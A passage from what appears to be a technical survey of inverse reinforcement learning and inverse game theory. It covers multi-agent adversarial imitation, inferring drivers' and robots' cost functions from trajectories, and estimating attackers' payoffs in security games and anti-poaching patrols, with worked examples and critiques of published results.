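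Recovering the reward therefore requires experts who play a unique equilibrium of this type with known precision, demonstrations that cover the relevant states, and training that reaches its optimum. Even then, the split between $g_i$ and $h_i$ may be wrong. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine proved a guarantee for this split in 2017, but only for a single agent, and they assumed a deterministic environment and a reward that depends only on the state. MA-AIRL lets the reward depend on the action too, and Yu and colleagues prove no such guarantee for several agents.

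### Good imitation with the wrong reward

Yu and colleagues compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL on three particle-world tasks, using 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The tasks were communication, keep-away, and navigation, in which three agents have to reach three landmarks. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports the returns (total true reward per run) and the linear correlation between learned and true rewards.

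| | Experts | Random play | MA-GAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: return | −43.2 | −391.3 | −52.8 | −47.5 |
| Communication: return | −12.7 | −125.8 | −12.8 | −12.7 |
| Navigation: correlation | | | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Communication: correlation | | | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Keep-away: average correlation | | | 0.45 | 0.69 |

In navigation, MA-GAIL closed 97% of the gap between random play and the experts, although its learned reward correlated only 0.56 with the true reward. Good imitation is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is right. MA-GAIL's correlation was high early in training and then fell, as the junction example would suggest, while MA-AIRL's stayed high.

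Payoffs can correlate highly with the true payoffs and still define a different game. Game A, the earlier variant of the Stag-Hare game, has no coordination problem, yet its payoffs have a correlation of 0.75 with the true ones over the four joint actions. That is higher than MA-AIRL's average in keep-away.

In keep-away, the expert agent's return was −6.8 against the expert adversary and −7.4 against MA-AIRL's adversary. If the game is zero-sum and the experts are in equilibrium, an imitator should not be able to hold the agent to a lower return than the expert adversary does. Either the experts were not quite in equilibrium or the difference is noise, which is plausible because both figures vary by about 0.3 between runs.

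### Unstable training and the cost of data

Updating a discriminator changes the reward its policy is trained to maximize, and updating that policy changes the environment for the other agents. Training can therefore cycle or get worse after improving. As a result, runs with different random seeds may produce different results, or adding demonstrations may lower the return.

In *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025) saw this kind of instability in both MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL as they increased the number of demonstrations from 500 to 2,000 in a pursuit task with ten simulated agents. Both methods also got worse as the number of agents grew. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) had already noted that MA-AIRL needed a lot of data and had been tested only with a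 few agents.

Tian and colleagues address this with symmetry. If a group of robots and its surroundings rotate by 90 degrees, the right actions rotate with them. Four rotations and four reflections turn each demonstration into eight, and the discriminator trains on the transformed versions as well as the originals.

They also tested MA-AIRL on real robots. Using symmetry reduced the total distance five robots travelled to gather in one place by 13%, from 668.6 to 580.8. It reduced the distance four robots travelled when chasing a fifth by 17%, from 1,237.7 to 1,023.8.

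Symmetry-guided MA-AIRL still performed worse with more agents. In a simulated task where agents have to align their directions of movement, it scored 286 with ten agents and 255 with twenty. The supporting theorem assumes that the experts' joint policy is optimal for one shared reward, so it applies to teams but not to rivals. The method also requires that the task actually has the symmetry being used. For example, a car trained on reflected recordings of traffic would learn to drive on the wrong side of the road.

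Other researchers have tried to do without the discriminator. According to *Imitation Learning of Correlated Policies in Stackelberg Games* (2025), adversarial methods need a lot of data because they rely on fresh simulator runs with the current policy. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that learns action values from the demonstrations, and tests it against MA-AIRL in a gem-collecting game, a cooking game and a highway simulator.

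### Demonstrations from several equilibria

Suppose that in half the recorded pairs in the Stag-Hare game both players always chose Stag, and in the other half both always chose Hare. Each player's overall record is half Stag and half Hare. Two policies that each choose Stag or Hare independently with equal probability match these records, so separate discriminators for the two players cannot distinguish the policies from the recorded players. But the two policies choose different actions half the time, which the recorded pairs never did.

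A centralised discriminator would detect the mismatches, but that does not solve the problem if the policies still act independently. Tossing coins, always choosing Stag and always choosing Hare fit its objective equally well, but none of them reproduces the record. The failure can therefore appear as miscoordination, if the agents toss coins, or as a loss of variety, if they always make the same choice. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a similar loss in driving simulations, called diversity collapse, in which all the agents come to behave alike.

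*MIMIC-D* (2025) uses diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise and can represent several distinct ways of doing a task. This may help agents coordinate over many steps if they can see which way their partners are taking. If the agents all act only once and at the same time, independent policies need a shared signal to coordinate, however flexible they are.

### Rewards tied to the opponents in the record

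MA-AIRL's theory uses joint actions, but its practical algorithm gives each agent a reward $g_i(s,a_i)$ that leaves out the other agents' actions at that step. If both players of the one-shot Stag-Hare game follow QRE at β = 1, the algorithm can learn only that Stag is worth 2.8 more than Hare, averaged over partners who choose Stag 94% of the time. With a new partner who always chooses Hare, an agent trained on this reward would still choose Stag 94% of the time and earn 0.06 on average, when it could earn 1.

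In a particle world, the state includes the other agents' positions, so the reward can depend on what they have done so far. But the network has learned only from positions the recorded opponents produced. More recordings of the same opponents may not help, as Bergerault and colleagues proved for a follower who faces a single fixed leader strategy.

The symptom is good performance with familiar partners and poor performance with new ones. The original tests were unlikely to reveal it, because Yu and colleagues tested their keep-away policies against the same experts who had supplied the demonstrations, and Song and colleagues used opponents cloned from such experts. An opponent trained to beat the learned policy would be a harder test. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) notes that policies from both behaviour cloning and adversarial imitation are exploitable in general games.

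## Inferring the objectives of drivers and robots from trajectories

A car's motion follows known physics, and most drivers want the same few things, such as making progress, keeping their distance from other cars and avoiding hard braking. Control engineers can therefore often do without a discriminator. They write down the equations of motion and a cost function with a few unknown weights, then look for the weights that would produce the recorded paths. Because positions and speeds vary continuously, the engineers can use calculus in this search.

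### Fixed plans and feedback rules

The usual model is a dynamic game. The state $x_t$ holds every agent's position and velocity at time $t$, and agent $i$ chooses a control $u_t^i$, such as acceleration and steering. The next state is $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t^1, \dots, u_t^N)$, and agent $i$ tries to make its total cost small:

$$J^i = \sum_t g^i(x_t, u_t^1, \dots, u_t^N;\, \theta^i),$$

where $\theta^i$ holds the unknown parameters. This is a Markov game with continuous states and actions.

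Such a game has two kinds of Nash equilibrium. In an open-loop equilibrium, each agent commits at the start to a whole sequence of controls, and each sequence is a best response to the others. In a feedback equilibrium, each agent follows a rule that gives its control in every state, and each rule is a best response to the others from every state.

Suppose a car has just merged, and the gap between it and the car behind is 10 metres too short. The front driver can widen the gap by speeding up, and the rear driver by slowing down. Over two time steps, each driver tries to minimize the sum of the squared shortfall left after each step and the squared distance that driver adds in each step. Each adds 3.64 metres and then 0.91 in the open-loop equilibrium, but 3.55 metres and then 0.97 in the feedback equilibrium. They add slightly less at first in the feedback equilibrium because each expects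 the other to respond to whatever shortfall remains. An observer who saw the feedback play but assumed open-loop plans would infer that the drivers gave the shortfall after the first step 11% less weight than they did.

Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and offline learning of player objectives from partial observations*, use open-loop equilibria because they are easier to compute, and point out that an agent that recomputes its plan at every step still reacts to the others. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, prefer feedback equilibria because real agents adjust as the situation changes.

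### What one step reveals

With a single step, the two kinds of equilibrium coincide. Suppose two agents push a shared state that starts at 0. Agent 1 wants it at 1 and applies a control of 0.4, while agent 2 wants it at 0.9 and applies 0.2, so the state ends at 0.6. Each agent's cost is $q_i(x-\tau_i)^2 + r_i u_i^2$, where $\tau_i$ is its target. At the best control, a slightly larger push would cost as much in effort as it saved in distance from the target:

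$$q_i(\tau_i - x) = r_i u_i.$$

For agent 1 this gives $0.4\,q_1 = 0.4\,r_1$, so $q_1/r_1 = 1$. For agent 2 it gives $0.3\,q_2 = 0.2\,r_2$, so $q_2/r_2 = 2/3$. As in other games, the weights themselves remain unknown.

The observer also has to know the targets. If agent 1's target were 2.6, the same control would imply a ratio of 0.2. The observer therefore cannot tell from a single step whether an agent cares a lot about a nearby target or a little about a distant one.

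### Fitting the optimality conditions to noisy records

Over several steps, a control also affects later states. Suppose the cost is a weighted sum of known terms, $g^i = \theta^i \cdot \tilde g^i$. The conditions for an open-loop equilibrium are then

$$\theta^i \cdot \nabla_{x_t}\tilde g^i + \lambda^i_{t-1} - (\nabla_{x_t} f)^\top \lambda^i_t = 0, \qquad \theta^i \cdot \nabla_{u^i_t}\tilde g^i - (\nabla_{u^i_t} f)^\top \lambda^i_t = 0.$$

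The costate $\lambda^i_t$ measures how much a small increase in the next state would reduce agent $i$'s remaining cost. If the observer has recorded every state and control exactly, only $\theta^i$ and the costates are unknown, and the equations are linear in both. The observer can solve the equations for one agent at a time, or minimise their total violation if they do not hold exactly. Simon Rothfuß and colleagues took this approach in 2017, and Chaitanya Awasthi and Andrew Lamperski extended it in 2020 to games with constraints.

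This method is fast but sensitive to measurement error. If the observer records the state in the one-step example as 0.7 instead of 0.6, the ratios come out as 1.33 and 1 instead of 1 and 0.67. Cameras also record positions rather than controls. If a camera measures a car's position ten times a second with an error of about 5 centimetres, an acceleration calculated from three successive positions has an error of about 12 metres per second squared, more than a car's hardest braking.

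Peters and colleagues published a different approach in 2021 and extended it in the 2023 paper. They treat the true trajectory as unknown too, and look for the most likely trajectory that is an equilibrium for some parameters. If the measurements $y_t$ have normally distributed errors with covariance $\Sigma_t$, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta,\,x,\,u,\,\lambda}\ \sum_t \big(y_t - h(x_t)\big)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} \big(y_t - h(x_t)\big) \quad \text{subject to the equilibrium conditions,}$$

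where $h(x_t)$ is what the sensor would measure without error. The controls need not appear in the data, because the equilibrium conditions fill them in. This works only if the record is long enough. In the one-step example, an observer who sees only the final state of 0.6 has one equation, $0.4\,(q_1/r_1) + 0.3\,(q_2/r_2) = 0.6$, for two unknown ratios.

Peters and colleagues compared their method with the older one in simulated traffic, including a highway with five cars. To help the older method, they first found the trajectory closest to the measurements that obeys the equations of motion. They report that their method coped better with noise, unmeasured parts of the state and missing time steps, and recovered the drivers' preferences more reliably. One likely reason is that the equations of motion alone filter out little noise. If the data contain only positions and a car can accelerate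 freely, some sequence of accelerations will take it through every noisy position. The equilibrium conditions are much stricter because a few weights have to generate the whole trajectory.

However, the problem is no longer convex, because the unknown weights multiply the unknown states. A solver can therefore stop at a poor solution, and the result depends on where it starts. The scale of the costs must also be set. In their main worked example, Peters and colleagues require all the agents' weights to sum to one, which excludes the all-zero solution but does not make weights comparable across agents.

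### Learning the feedback rule first

If the equations of motion are linear and the costs quadratic, each agent's control in a feedback equilibrium is a linear function of the state, $u_t^i = -K_t^i x_t$. In the merging example, each driver removes 35% of the shortfall in the first step and a third of the remainder in the second, however large the shortfall is.

Günther, Thömmes and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Linear—Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games*, use this to infer costs in three steps:

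1. They compare many recordings at the same moment and estimate $K_t^i$ by regressing the controls on the states. Random disturbances help here, because they push the state to different places and show how the agents respond.
2. They substitute these rules into the Riccati equations, which work backwards in time to find what each state will cost each agent. With the rules known, the equations are linear in the unknown weights.
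3. They estimate the size of the disturbances from the motion that the controls do not explain.

The second step determines an agent's weights up to a common factor if the equations have enough rank. This requires each agent's controls to act directly on every component of the state. Cars do not meet this requirement, because two cars on a plane have eight state components (two position and two velocity coordinates each), and a driver who chooses an acceleration directly changes only two of them. Several sets of weights would then fit even perfect data.

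The simulation in *Inverse Linear—Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* avoids this difficulty because both agents can push both components of a two-component state. With 20 recordings and the equations evaluated at 20 moments, the calculation took 1.4 seconds, and the largest error in the average controls was 6%. Using all 500 moments took 16.8 seconds and reduced that error to 0.005%. These errors measure how well the inferred costs reproduce the motion, not how close they are to the true costs.

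In 2023, Negar Mehr and colleagues published forward and inverse methods for maximum-entropy dynamic games, in which agents may not always choose their best control. According to Liu and colleagues, the inverse method repeatedly adjusts the cost weights to bring the learned policy closer to the demonstrations. The behavioural model resembles quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in that each control has a probability density proportional to $\exp(-\beta \times \text{cost})$. When costs are quadratic, the controls are normally distributed around the best one.

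The spread of the controls is then informative too. In the one-step example, agent 1's controls have variance $1/(2\beta(q_1+r_1))$. If their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.1, then $\beta(q_1+r_1)$ is 50. Since the ratio of the weights is 1, $\beta q_1$ and $\beta r_1$ are both 25. As before, the observer cannot separate the precision $\beta$ from the weights.

### A goal or an obstacle?

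A robot may turn sharply because its objective favors that direction or because another robot is in its path. Suppose a robot starts at 0, has a target of 1, and gives equal weight to the squared distance left to the target and the squared distance it moves, which measures effort. Left alone it would stop at 0.5, but another robot forces it to stop at 0.3. An observer who overlooks the obstruction infers that the ratio of the target weight to the effort weight is 0.43 instead of 1. An observer who knows about the obstruction can conclude only that the ratio is at least 0.43.

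*Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies games in which the agents share constraints, such as keeping a minimum distance. It assumes that the observer knows these constraints and each agent's full feedback rule. The constraints apply to the average trajectory, so they shift an agent's control without changing how strongly it reacts to disturbances. That reaction gives the weight ratio of 1 in the example. The shift combines the effects of the target and the constraint, and the method tries to separate them using the fact that a constraint has no effect unless the agents are at its limit.

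That is not enough when a constraint does bind. An unobstructed robot with a target of 0.6 would also stop at 0.3, and so would a robot with any higher target that the obstruction held back. Observing the same robot without the obstruction would distinguish these cases. Ren and Kamgarpour calculate the pressure from a formula for the average trajectory that leaves out the agents' targets. In 100 simulated games with three agents, the costs they recovered closely reproduced the agents' behaviour. But every agent was heading for the origin, where the omission makes no difference, so the test does not show that the method can separate a target from a constraint.

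Ren and Kamgarpour also ask whether recovered costs still work when the equations of motion change, though only for games without constraints. They prove that the extra cost from using slightly wrong weights on slightly different vehicles grows in proportion to the errors. However, the constant in this bound grows exponentially with the square of the number of time steps, so the bound is not very informative for long plans. Their experiment with three small wheeled robots is more informative. They recovered costs from an equilibrium calculated for the laboratory floor, then used those costs to control the robots on other surfaces.

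| Surface | Average difference in cost | Change in the equations of motion |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory floor | 0.77 | none |
| Sheet of paper | 2.46 | 0.195 |
| Fabric | 6.13 | 0.618 |
| Wet floor | 42.25 | 2.81 |

On the wet floor the wheels slipped and the robots did not move. On the other surfaces they roughly followed the intended paths.

### Inferring intentions while driving

A robot in traffic has to infer other drivers' objectives while choosing its own actions. Peters and colleagues adapt their method to this setting by fitting an equilibrium trajectory to a window of recent measurements and extending it beyond the window. The part inside the window is an estimate of what has happened, and the rest is a prediction.

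Filtering instead updates an earlier estimate with each new measurement. Simon Le Cleac'h, Mac Schwager and Zachary Manchester used it in LUCIDGames, published in 2020. Their method keeps a best guess of the cost parameters and a measure of how uncertain that guess is. It solves the game for a few parameter values around the guess, compares the predicted motion with what the other drivers did next, and adjusts the guess.

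Another option is to differentiate through the game solver, as described earlier for quantal response equilibrium. In the one-step example, raising agent 1's weight ratio by 0.1 moves the final state by about 0.015. If the robot predicts a state of 0.60, sees 0.63, and attributes the whole difference to agent 1, it should raise the ratio by about 0.2. Xinjie Liu, Lasse Peters and Javier Alonso-Mora used such derivatives in 2023 for games with constraints, where the derivative can jump when a constraint begins to bind.

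Each of these methods can leave a robot too confident. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who has just entered a junction and may go straight or turn left. Suppose 70% of drivers go straight. The game predicts a speed of 9 metres per second for a driver going straight and 8 for one turning left, and the robot measures 8.8 with a standard error of 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the driver will go straight rises only to 76%. A maximum-likelihood method returns "straight", and a robot that relies on it ignores a 24% chance that the driver will turn across its path. A filter that keeps a single best guess may do no better, because averaging the two possible destinations gives a point that the driver is not heading for in either case.

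A particle filter can represent both possibilities by tracking many parameter values at once, but it has to solve a game for each. Jain and colleagues solve the games during training instead. They train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate data resembling its training examples, with a differentiable game solver inside it. The network outputs goals or other parameters, the solver computes how agents with those parameters would move, and training makes this motion resemble the recordings. This doesn't require labels for the drivers' true goals. While driving, the robot draws likely parameters from the network without solving any games. It can also use camera images, so it can infer a driver's intention from a turn signal before the car's motion shows it. Jain and colleagues report more accurate inference and safer driving than with maximum likelihood, without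 a loss of efficiency. Their experiments include tests in a photorealistic driving simulator.

Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025), in *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, model each agent's behaviour as a distribution over trajectories. They first learn how each agent would move given its own past and its goal. They then learn an interaction cost that makes trajectories close to other agents less likely. Training takes less than 20 minutes with fewer than 100 demonstrations. In simulations with four other agents crossing its path, a robot using this method did about as well as one given the true game.

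The learned interaction cost may be too low, however, because the first stage uses recordings in which agents were already avoiding one another. Suppose people swerve 95% of the time when someone is in their way and 5% of the time otherwise, and each case makes up half the recordings. The first stage learns that people swerve half the time. An interaction cost of 2.9 is then enough to raise that rate to 95% when someone is in the way, but the true cost, measured from the 5% baseline, is 5.9.

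### A complete system and its results

Liu and colleagues train a neural network that takes the agents' recent trajectories and a map, and returns weights on four penalties: distance from the goal, closeness to other agents, leaving the lane, and effort. Training makes each demonstration more probable than 30 alternative trajectories from the same starting point. A planner then computes a feedback equilibrium with an added penalty for departing from a reference policy. This added penalty grows when agents come close to each other or to an obstacle.

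They compared the system with three others over 50 simulated trials. The first, KLGame, is an earlier method that also has a reference policy but fixes the strength of the penalty. The second is an open-loop game that follows Peters and colleagues. The third uses no game and assumes that other agents keep their current velocity. Each table cell gives the number of collisions, then the average distance between the planned and true positions.

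| Task | Liu and colleagues | KLGame | Open-loop game | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents swap places | 0; 0.13 | 0; 0.15 | 0; 0.12 | 0; 0.12 |
| Four agents swap places | 2; 3.21 | 3; 3.27 | 6; 7.25 | 2; 5.22 |
| Twenty agents swap places | 4; 18.63 | 7; 21.35 | 15; 32.44 | 12; 28.92 |
| Five cars at a merge | 0; 11.03 | 2; 13.20 | 3; 16.09 | 6; 15.26 |

The system had the fewest collisions, or tied for the fewest, in every task. The open-loop game did worse than constant-velocity prediction with four agents and with twenty, so using a game model does not guarantee better planning. The open-loop method also lacks the neural network and the reference policy, so the table does not isolate the benefit of feedback.

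The demonstrations came from simulations, so the comparison does not test whether the system can recover what human drivers want. The planner also starts its search from the expert's trajectory, which may account for some of its accuracy. The paper's measure of parameter error is one minus the average cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights. This cannot exceed 2, but the reported values go up to 6.51, so they can't be used to judge how well the system recovers the weights.

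Liu and colleagues attribute a drop in collisions at the merge, from two to none, to a training penalty for breaking physical rules. As written, however, the penalty depends only on the demonstrations, not on the weights the network is learning, so it could not affect training. Either the software uses a different formula or the drop was due to chance.

### Local equilibria and drivers who do not think strategically

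When two robots meet head-on, they can both pass on the left or both pass on the right. Each choice is a local equilibrium, meaning that neither robot would benefit from a small change to its own path. If the robots passed on the left but the observer's solver finds the equilibrium on the right, no weights will fit well, and the best fit may wrongly put almost no weight on the distance between the robots. Starting the solver from the recorded paths usually avoids this, but it doesn't help predict a meeting where the robots have not yet chosen a side.

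The optimality conditions can also hold where there is no equilibrium. If two robots drive straight at each other, a small move to the left reduces the danger as much as a small move to the right. The slope of the cost in the sideways direction is therefore zero, and the sideways conditions hold however strongly the robots want to avoid a collision. An observer who checks only the optimality conditions could conclude that robots that crash are acting rationally.

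Some drivers do not consider what others will do. Suppose agent 1 in the one-step example does not notice agent 2 and expects to push the state alone. Its control of 0.4 then implies a weight ratio of 2/3, but an observer who assumes equilibrium would infer a ratio of 1. On the simulated junctions described earlier, where drivers had no coordinating signal, a model in which drivers respond noisily to each other's last action fitted better than correlated equilibrium.

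Computing time limits how many of these possibilities a robot can consider. Liu and colleagues' planner took 35 milliseconds per step in tests with two small robots and a human participant, well within the 100 milliseconds available. At that speed, a particle filter with 100 hypotheses would need 3.5 seconds per step if it solved the games one after another.

### Whether a game improves predictions

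A neural network can learn to predict traffic from recordings without any model of what drivers want. Jain and colleagues cite two studies from 2023, by Christopher Diehl and colleagues and by Justin Lidard and colleagues, that added a game to such a network. In Lidard's version, a game solver refines the network's predictions. In both studies, adding the game improved forecasts on recordings of real people. These results support combining the two approaches, but they do not show that a game with a few hand-chosen costs would by itself predict better than a learned predictor.

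Recovered costs may help most in situations missing from the recordings, as with the fee for choosing Stag. If the recorded drivers merged only into large gaps, a network trained on the recordings will have few examples of the car behind braking, and may predict that the car will keep its speed even when the gap is small. A game that includes the cost of a collision would predict braking, if the driver behind is paying attention and the inferred cost is roughly right.

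## Estimating an attacker's payoffs in security games

Someone planning to attack an airport can watch the guards for weeks first. Security planners model this as a Stackelberg security game. The defender commits to a random patrol. The attacker learns the patrol's probabilities, but not where the guards will be on a given day, and then picks one target. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes uses of these games at airports and ports, on trains and in wildlife protection.

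Let $x_t$ be the probability that a guard covers target $t$. With $K$ guards, these probabilities can add up to at most $K$. An attacker who chooses $t$ gets a reward $R_t$ if no guard is there and a penalty $P_t$, a negative number, if one is. The attacker's expected payoff is

$$U_t = (1-x_t)\,R_t + x_t P_t.$$

The defender usually knows its own losses, but it needs $R_t$ and $P_t$ to predict where the attacker will go.

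### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose an airport has two terminals and one guard. A successful attack is worth 6 to the attacker at terminal 1 and 4 at terminal 2, and a caught attacker gets nothing. The defender wants to make success as unlikely as possible, so it guards terminal 1 60% of the time. The attacker then expects 2.4 from either terminal. By the usual convention it breaks the tie in the defender's favour and attacks terminal 1, where it succeeds 40% of the time. (The defender can remove the tie by guarding terminal 1 very slightly less.)

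A defender who estimates the values at 7 and 3 spends 70% of the time guarding terminal 1. The attacker goes to terminal 2 and succeeds 70% of the time. An estimate of 5 and 5 is just as far from the truth, but it leads the defender to guard the terminals equally. The attacker then goes to terminal 1 and succeeds only 50% of the time.

Some attackers may not watch the patrols. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that the defender can often use the same strategy either way. If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, the best patrol strategy to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The defender still needs the attacker's payoffs to calculate this strategy.

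### Payoffs from past attacks

Early systems relied on expert judgement for an attacker's payoffs. Where attacks are common, an analyst can instead estimate the payoffs from records of past patrols and attacks. A perfectly rational attacker would reveal little, because it would hit the same target for as long as the patrol stayed the same. An attacker that makes mistakes also hits other targets, and so reveals how it ranks them.

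The quantal response model applies the logit rule to the attacker's expected payoffs, so the log odds of an attack on $t$ rather than $s$ are $\beta\,(U_t - U_s)$. Only the attacker's choice is noisy, because the defender chooses the patrol strategy by computer, and the attacker knows that strategy. The analyst therefore does not need to solve for a fixed point, as they would in quantal response equilibrium (QRE).

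Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, doubted that people multiply rewards by probabilities. Their subjective utility model replaces the expected payoff with a weighted sum, so the probability of an attack on $t$ is

$$q_t = \frac{\exp(w_1 x_t + w_2 R_t + w_3 P_t)}{\sum_s \exp(w_1 x_s + w_2 R_s + w_3 P_s)}.$$

Fitting the weights is again a logit regression, with β set to 1. Nguyen and colleagues estimated weights of −9.85 on coverage, 0.37 on reward and 0.15 on penalty. With these weights, guarding a target ten percentage points more often cuts the odds of an attack on it by 63%, as much as lowering its reward by 2.7 points would. Extra coverage has the same effect on the odds at every target in the subjective utility model, whereas in the quantal response model it deters attackers more at targets where they have more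 to gain or lose.

### How the weights change the patrol

Suppose one guard protects three targets. The attacker's reward for a successful attack is 8 at A, 6 at B and 1 at C, and the penalty for a failed attack is −1 at every target. The defender loses 4 if an attack succeeds at A or B, but 10 if it succeeds at C, which might be a control room with nothing worth stealing. The defender loses nothing if an attack fails. The best patrol depends on how the defender expects the attacker to choose a target.

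| Assumed attacker | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Quantal response, β = 0.77 | 44% | 41% | 15% |
| Subjective utility, weights above | 33% | 30% | 37% |

A rational attacker would never choose C, so the first patrol leaves it unguarded. If attackers follow the subjective utility model, 88% of them attack C, and the defender loses 9.0 on average, compared with 2.8 under the third patrol. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated weights for security experts (−11.0, 0.54 and 0.35). With these weights, C's share of the guard's time falls from 37% to 31%, because experts care more about rewards.

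The 88% is a rough estimate. The quantal response model predicts only 10% for the same patrol, and the subjective utility weights come from games with eight targets and three guards, where few targets may have been completely unguarded.

### Tests with human attackers

In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) tested attacker models in an online game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport, extending their 2011 study. Three guards protected eight gates. Players saw the reward, the penalty and the chance of meeting a guard at each gate, then chose one to open. The researchers combined seven sets of payoffs with ten patrols to make 70 games, and at least 80 people played each one. Players earned a cent per point and learned their results only at the end.

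Patrols based on quantal response did significantly better for the defender than patrols based on perfect rationality in six of the seven sets. Some competing methods did badly because they left unattractive targets almost unguarded. About 10% of players chose one such target, even though it offered the attacker a reward of 1 and a penalty of −10. Quantal response was no better than perfect rationality at predicting the most popular target, and both mispredicted the choices of 67% of players, but it was better at predicting how the remaining choices would be spread.

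A rival method called MATCH then outperformed quantal response without modelling the attacker's mistakes. It limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake in proportion to the attacker's own loss. Nguyen and colleagues developed the subjective utility model in response. They fitted it to ten games played by 33 people and tested its predictions on 100 other sets of payoffs. Its predictions were statistically consistent with players' choices in 51% of those sets, compared with 8% for quantal response.

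They then compared patrols in experiments with 547 people, using 22 sets of payoffs. The table shows the number of sets in which one method did significantly better for the defender.

| Attackers | Subjective utility better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
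| Online workers, 24 targets, weights re-estimated | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 27 experts were current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. They played more rationally than the online workers, with an estimated β of 0.91 against 0.77, but patrols designed for a perfectly rational attacker still did worse than subjective utility patrols in all 22 payoff sets, and significantly worse in 19. The advantage over MATCH is less certain, because when the researchers gave MATCH the same utility function and tuned its main parameter, subjective utility won only five sets and MATCH won three. They also chose payoff sets for which the methods produced different patrols, so the differences in performance may be smaller in typical games.

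The model also failed in a more basic way in later experiments that De Nittis and Trovò describe. The estimated weight on coverage was positive, as if guards attracted attackers, although players mostly attacked targets with moderate or low coverage. A newer model, SHARP, replaces coverage with an S-shaped function of it, which can represent players who underrate low and medium chances of capture. It can also represent players returning to the kinds of target where they have succeeded before.

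### How much data, and what kind

Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, study a version of the model in which each target has its own unknown attractiveness $c_t$, and attack probabilities are proportional to $\exp(w x_t + c_t)$. They show that the number of recorded attacks needed to learn this model grows as $T \log T$, where $T$ is the number of targets. Going from 8 targets to 24 therefore requires about 4.6 times as many attacks.

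These attacks also have to come from varied patrols because, as in other leader-follower games, responses to one fixed strategy leave the follower's payoffs open. Suppose guards always cover area A half the time and area B a fifth of the time, and attackers choose the two equally often. A coverage weight of −4 fits if A's attractiveness exceeds B's by 1.2, and a weight of −10 fits if it exceeds it by 3. If the guards now cover A 70% of the time and leave B alone, A's share of the attacks falls to 17% in the first case and 2% in the second. Sinha and colleagues use this problem to explain why models that had predicted attacks well sometimes produced poor patrols. (A defender can also vary its patrols on purpose, which is a subject for the next section.)

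An analyst can try to avoid estimating the attacker's payoffs. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, trained a neural network to predict the defender's payoff directly from its patrol. But they used 5,000 randomly chosen patrols against simulated attackers for each game, and no real defender has a comparable record.

### Training for the patrol instead of the prediction

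Even with varied data, the most accurate model may not give the best patrol. In the airport example, two estimates with the same error led to success rates of 50% and 70%. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, therefore train the attacker model to raise the defender's payoff. Their method has four steps:

1. For each past game, estimate every target's attractiveness by taking the logarithm of its share of attacks and subtracting the effect of coverage, $w x_t$.
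2. Have a neural network predict attractiveness from the targets' features.
3. Compute the best patrol against those predictions.
4. Calculate how this patrol would have done against the estimates from step 1, and adjust the network to improve the result.

The last step requires the derivative of the best patrol with respect to the predictions. The patrol problem isn't convex, so the method approximates it with a quadratic problem around its solution and differentiates that.

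Perrault and colleagues tested this on the choices that Nguyen and colleagues had recorded. When Perrault's team varied the number of attacks recorded per game, their network raised the defender's payoff by up to 28% with 8 targets and up to 66% with 24, compared with a network trained for accuracy. When they varied the number of games, the increase was up to 33% with 8 targets. These percentages apparently compare the networks' gains over a patrol that treats all targets as equally attractive. The difference was statistically significant with 24 targets and borderline with 8. Their network's predictions were 2–20% worse by the usual measure, cross-entropy. In simulations, its errors were mostly on targets that mattered little to the defender, and its advantage shrank as data became plentiful.

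However, the researchers tested the new patrols against simulated attackers rather than human players, and the simulation used the same subjective utility model that their method assumes. A network trained this way is also a poor guide to what attackers value, because its training does not reward accuracy on unimportant targets.

### Poachers and the snares nobody finds

Wildlife protection is the main field where defenders have enough attacks to learn from. Poachers return often and spend little time studying patrols, so their mistakes matter more than those of someone planning a single attack on an airport. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang et al., 2025) uses records from two Ugandan parks, Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth, where rangers carry GPS trackers, note signs of illegal activity and remove wire snares. The paper divides each park into one-kilometre squares and records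 how far rangers walked in each square every month and whether they found anything. It adds features such as rainfall, elevation and distance to rivers and villages.

Rangers miss many well-hidden snares, and they miss more where they patrol less. Suppose poachers are active in 30% of months in a heavily patrolled area, where rangers detect them 80% of the time, and in 50% of months in a lightly patrolled area, where rangers detect them 20% of the time. Rangers would then record poaching in 24% of months in the first area and 10% in the second. An analyst who treated these records as complete would conclude that poachers prefer the area with more rangers.

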